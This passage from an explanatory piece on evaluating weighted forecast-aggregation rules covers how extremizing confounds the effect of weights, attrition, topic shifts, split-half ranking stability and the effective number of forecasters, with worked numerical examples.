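Extremizing also makes it hard to tell what the weights contribute. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), extremizing is likely to improve a weighted average of calibrated forecasts whatever the weights are. So if a weighted and extremized forecast beats the plain mean, that is little evidence that the weights helped. The same is true if the weighted forecast also favors recent forecasts.

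*Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020) adds to its baselines in steps, which separates the effect of weighting from that of extremizing. It starts with an average that favours recent forecasts, then adds extremizing, then adds weights for past performance. The effect of the weights is the difference between the last two versions. Each extremized version needs its own extremizing factor, because weights that favour bold people already push the combined forecast away from 0.5. For example, if the weighted forecast is 0.8 where the simple average is 0.7, extremizing the average by a factor of 1.64 also gives 0.8. If the weighted forecasts are consistently bolder by about this much, the organiser should extremize the simple average to match and score it again. If the gain disappears, the weights helped only by making the forecasts more extreme.

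People who leave the panel can distort the test in two ways. If the organiser tests only people who were active in both periods, the panel is more committed than the real one, and the test doesn't show how the rule treats newcomers. If the organiser instead keeps a fixed list of the top ten and four of them stop forecasting, the test covers only six people. Stale forecasts from people who have left do further harm, as the Metaculus test suggested. The organiser should record how many of the chosen people answered each question and compare the rule with an average of everyone who answered, including people without a track record. McAndrew and colleagues list missing predictions among the major challenges in combining forecasts.

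A rule can also pass a fair test and then fail because the topics change. If the first period was mostly about elections and the next is mostly about inflation, the weights are based on the wrong skill. In the version of ForecastBench that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts, so the overall average depended heavily on that subject. An organiser can check for this by comparing each topic's share of the questions in the two periods and calculating the rule's gain on each topic.

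### What an organiser can learn sooner

Some checks need far fewer than 2,000 questions because they use every forecaster's scores or don't need outcomes at all.

The most useful of these is the stability of the ranking, measured by correlating people's skill scores on two halves of the resolved questions. With 50 forecasters, the standard error is about 0.14 if the true correlation is near zero, so a result of 0.5 would be clear evidence of lasting differences. If the correlation between halves is r, the reliability of the full record is 2r/(1 + r), and the correlation between the full record and true skill is the square root of that. A correlation of 0.2 between halves implies one of about 0.58 with true skill, barely above the 0.56 needed to beat the whole panel in the earlier example of picking the best five of fifty. Questions about the same events should stay in the same half, because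 shared luck would otherwise make the ranking look more stable than it is.

Before any test question resolves, the organiser can measure how concentrated the weights are by using the largest weight or the effective number of forecasters, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose one person in a panel of thirty has a weight of 0.40 and the other 29 share the rest equally. The squared weights sum to 0.172, so the effective number is 5.8. If everyone has an error variance of 0.10 and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the combined forecast has an error variance of 0.042, compared with 0.032 under equal weights. The favoured person has to be good enough to offset this 30% increase in error variance. The organiser should calculate the effective number separately for each question, using only the people who answered it, because a panel with an effective number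 of 15 overall may have only three on a question that most members skipped.

We can also measure how far the rule moves the forecast before outcomes are known. *Who has the best probabilities?* shows that if the rule's forecasts typically differ from the simple average by only 0.02, the standard deviation of the score differences caused by chance is at most 0.02. Such a rule can do little harm, but it can also do little good unless the simple average is far from the truth.

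Results by topic need more care because, with 50 questions spread over five topics, each topic's average gain has a standard error of about 0.025, five times the gain of 0.005 in the example. Skill scores are more informative here than gains. If the people who rank highest on politics also rank highly on economics, one set of weights can work for both. If the two rankings are unrelated even among people with long records on both topics, a track record on one is no reason to favour anyone on the other.
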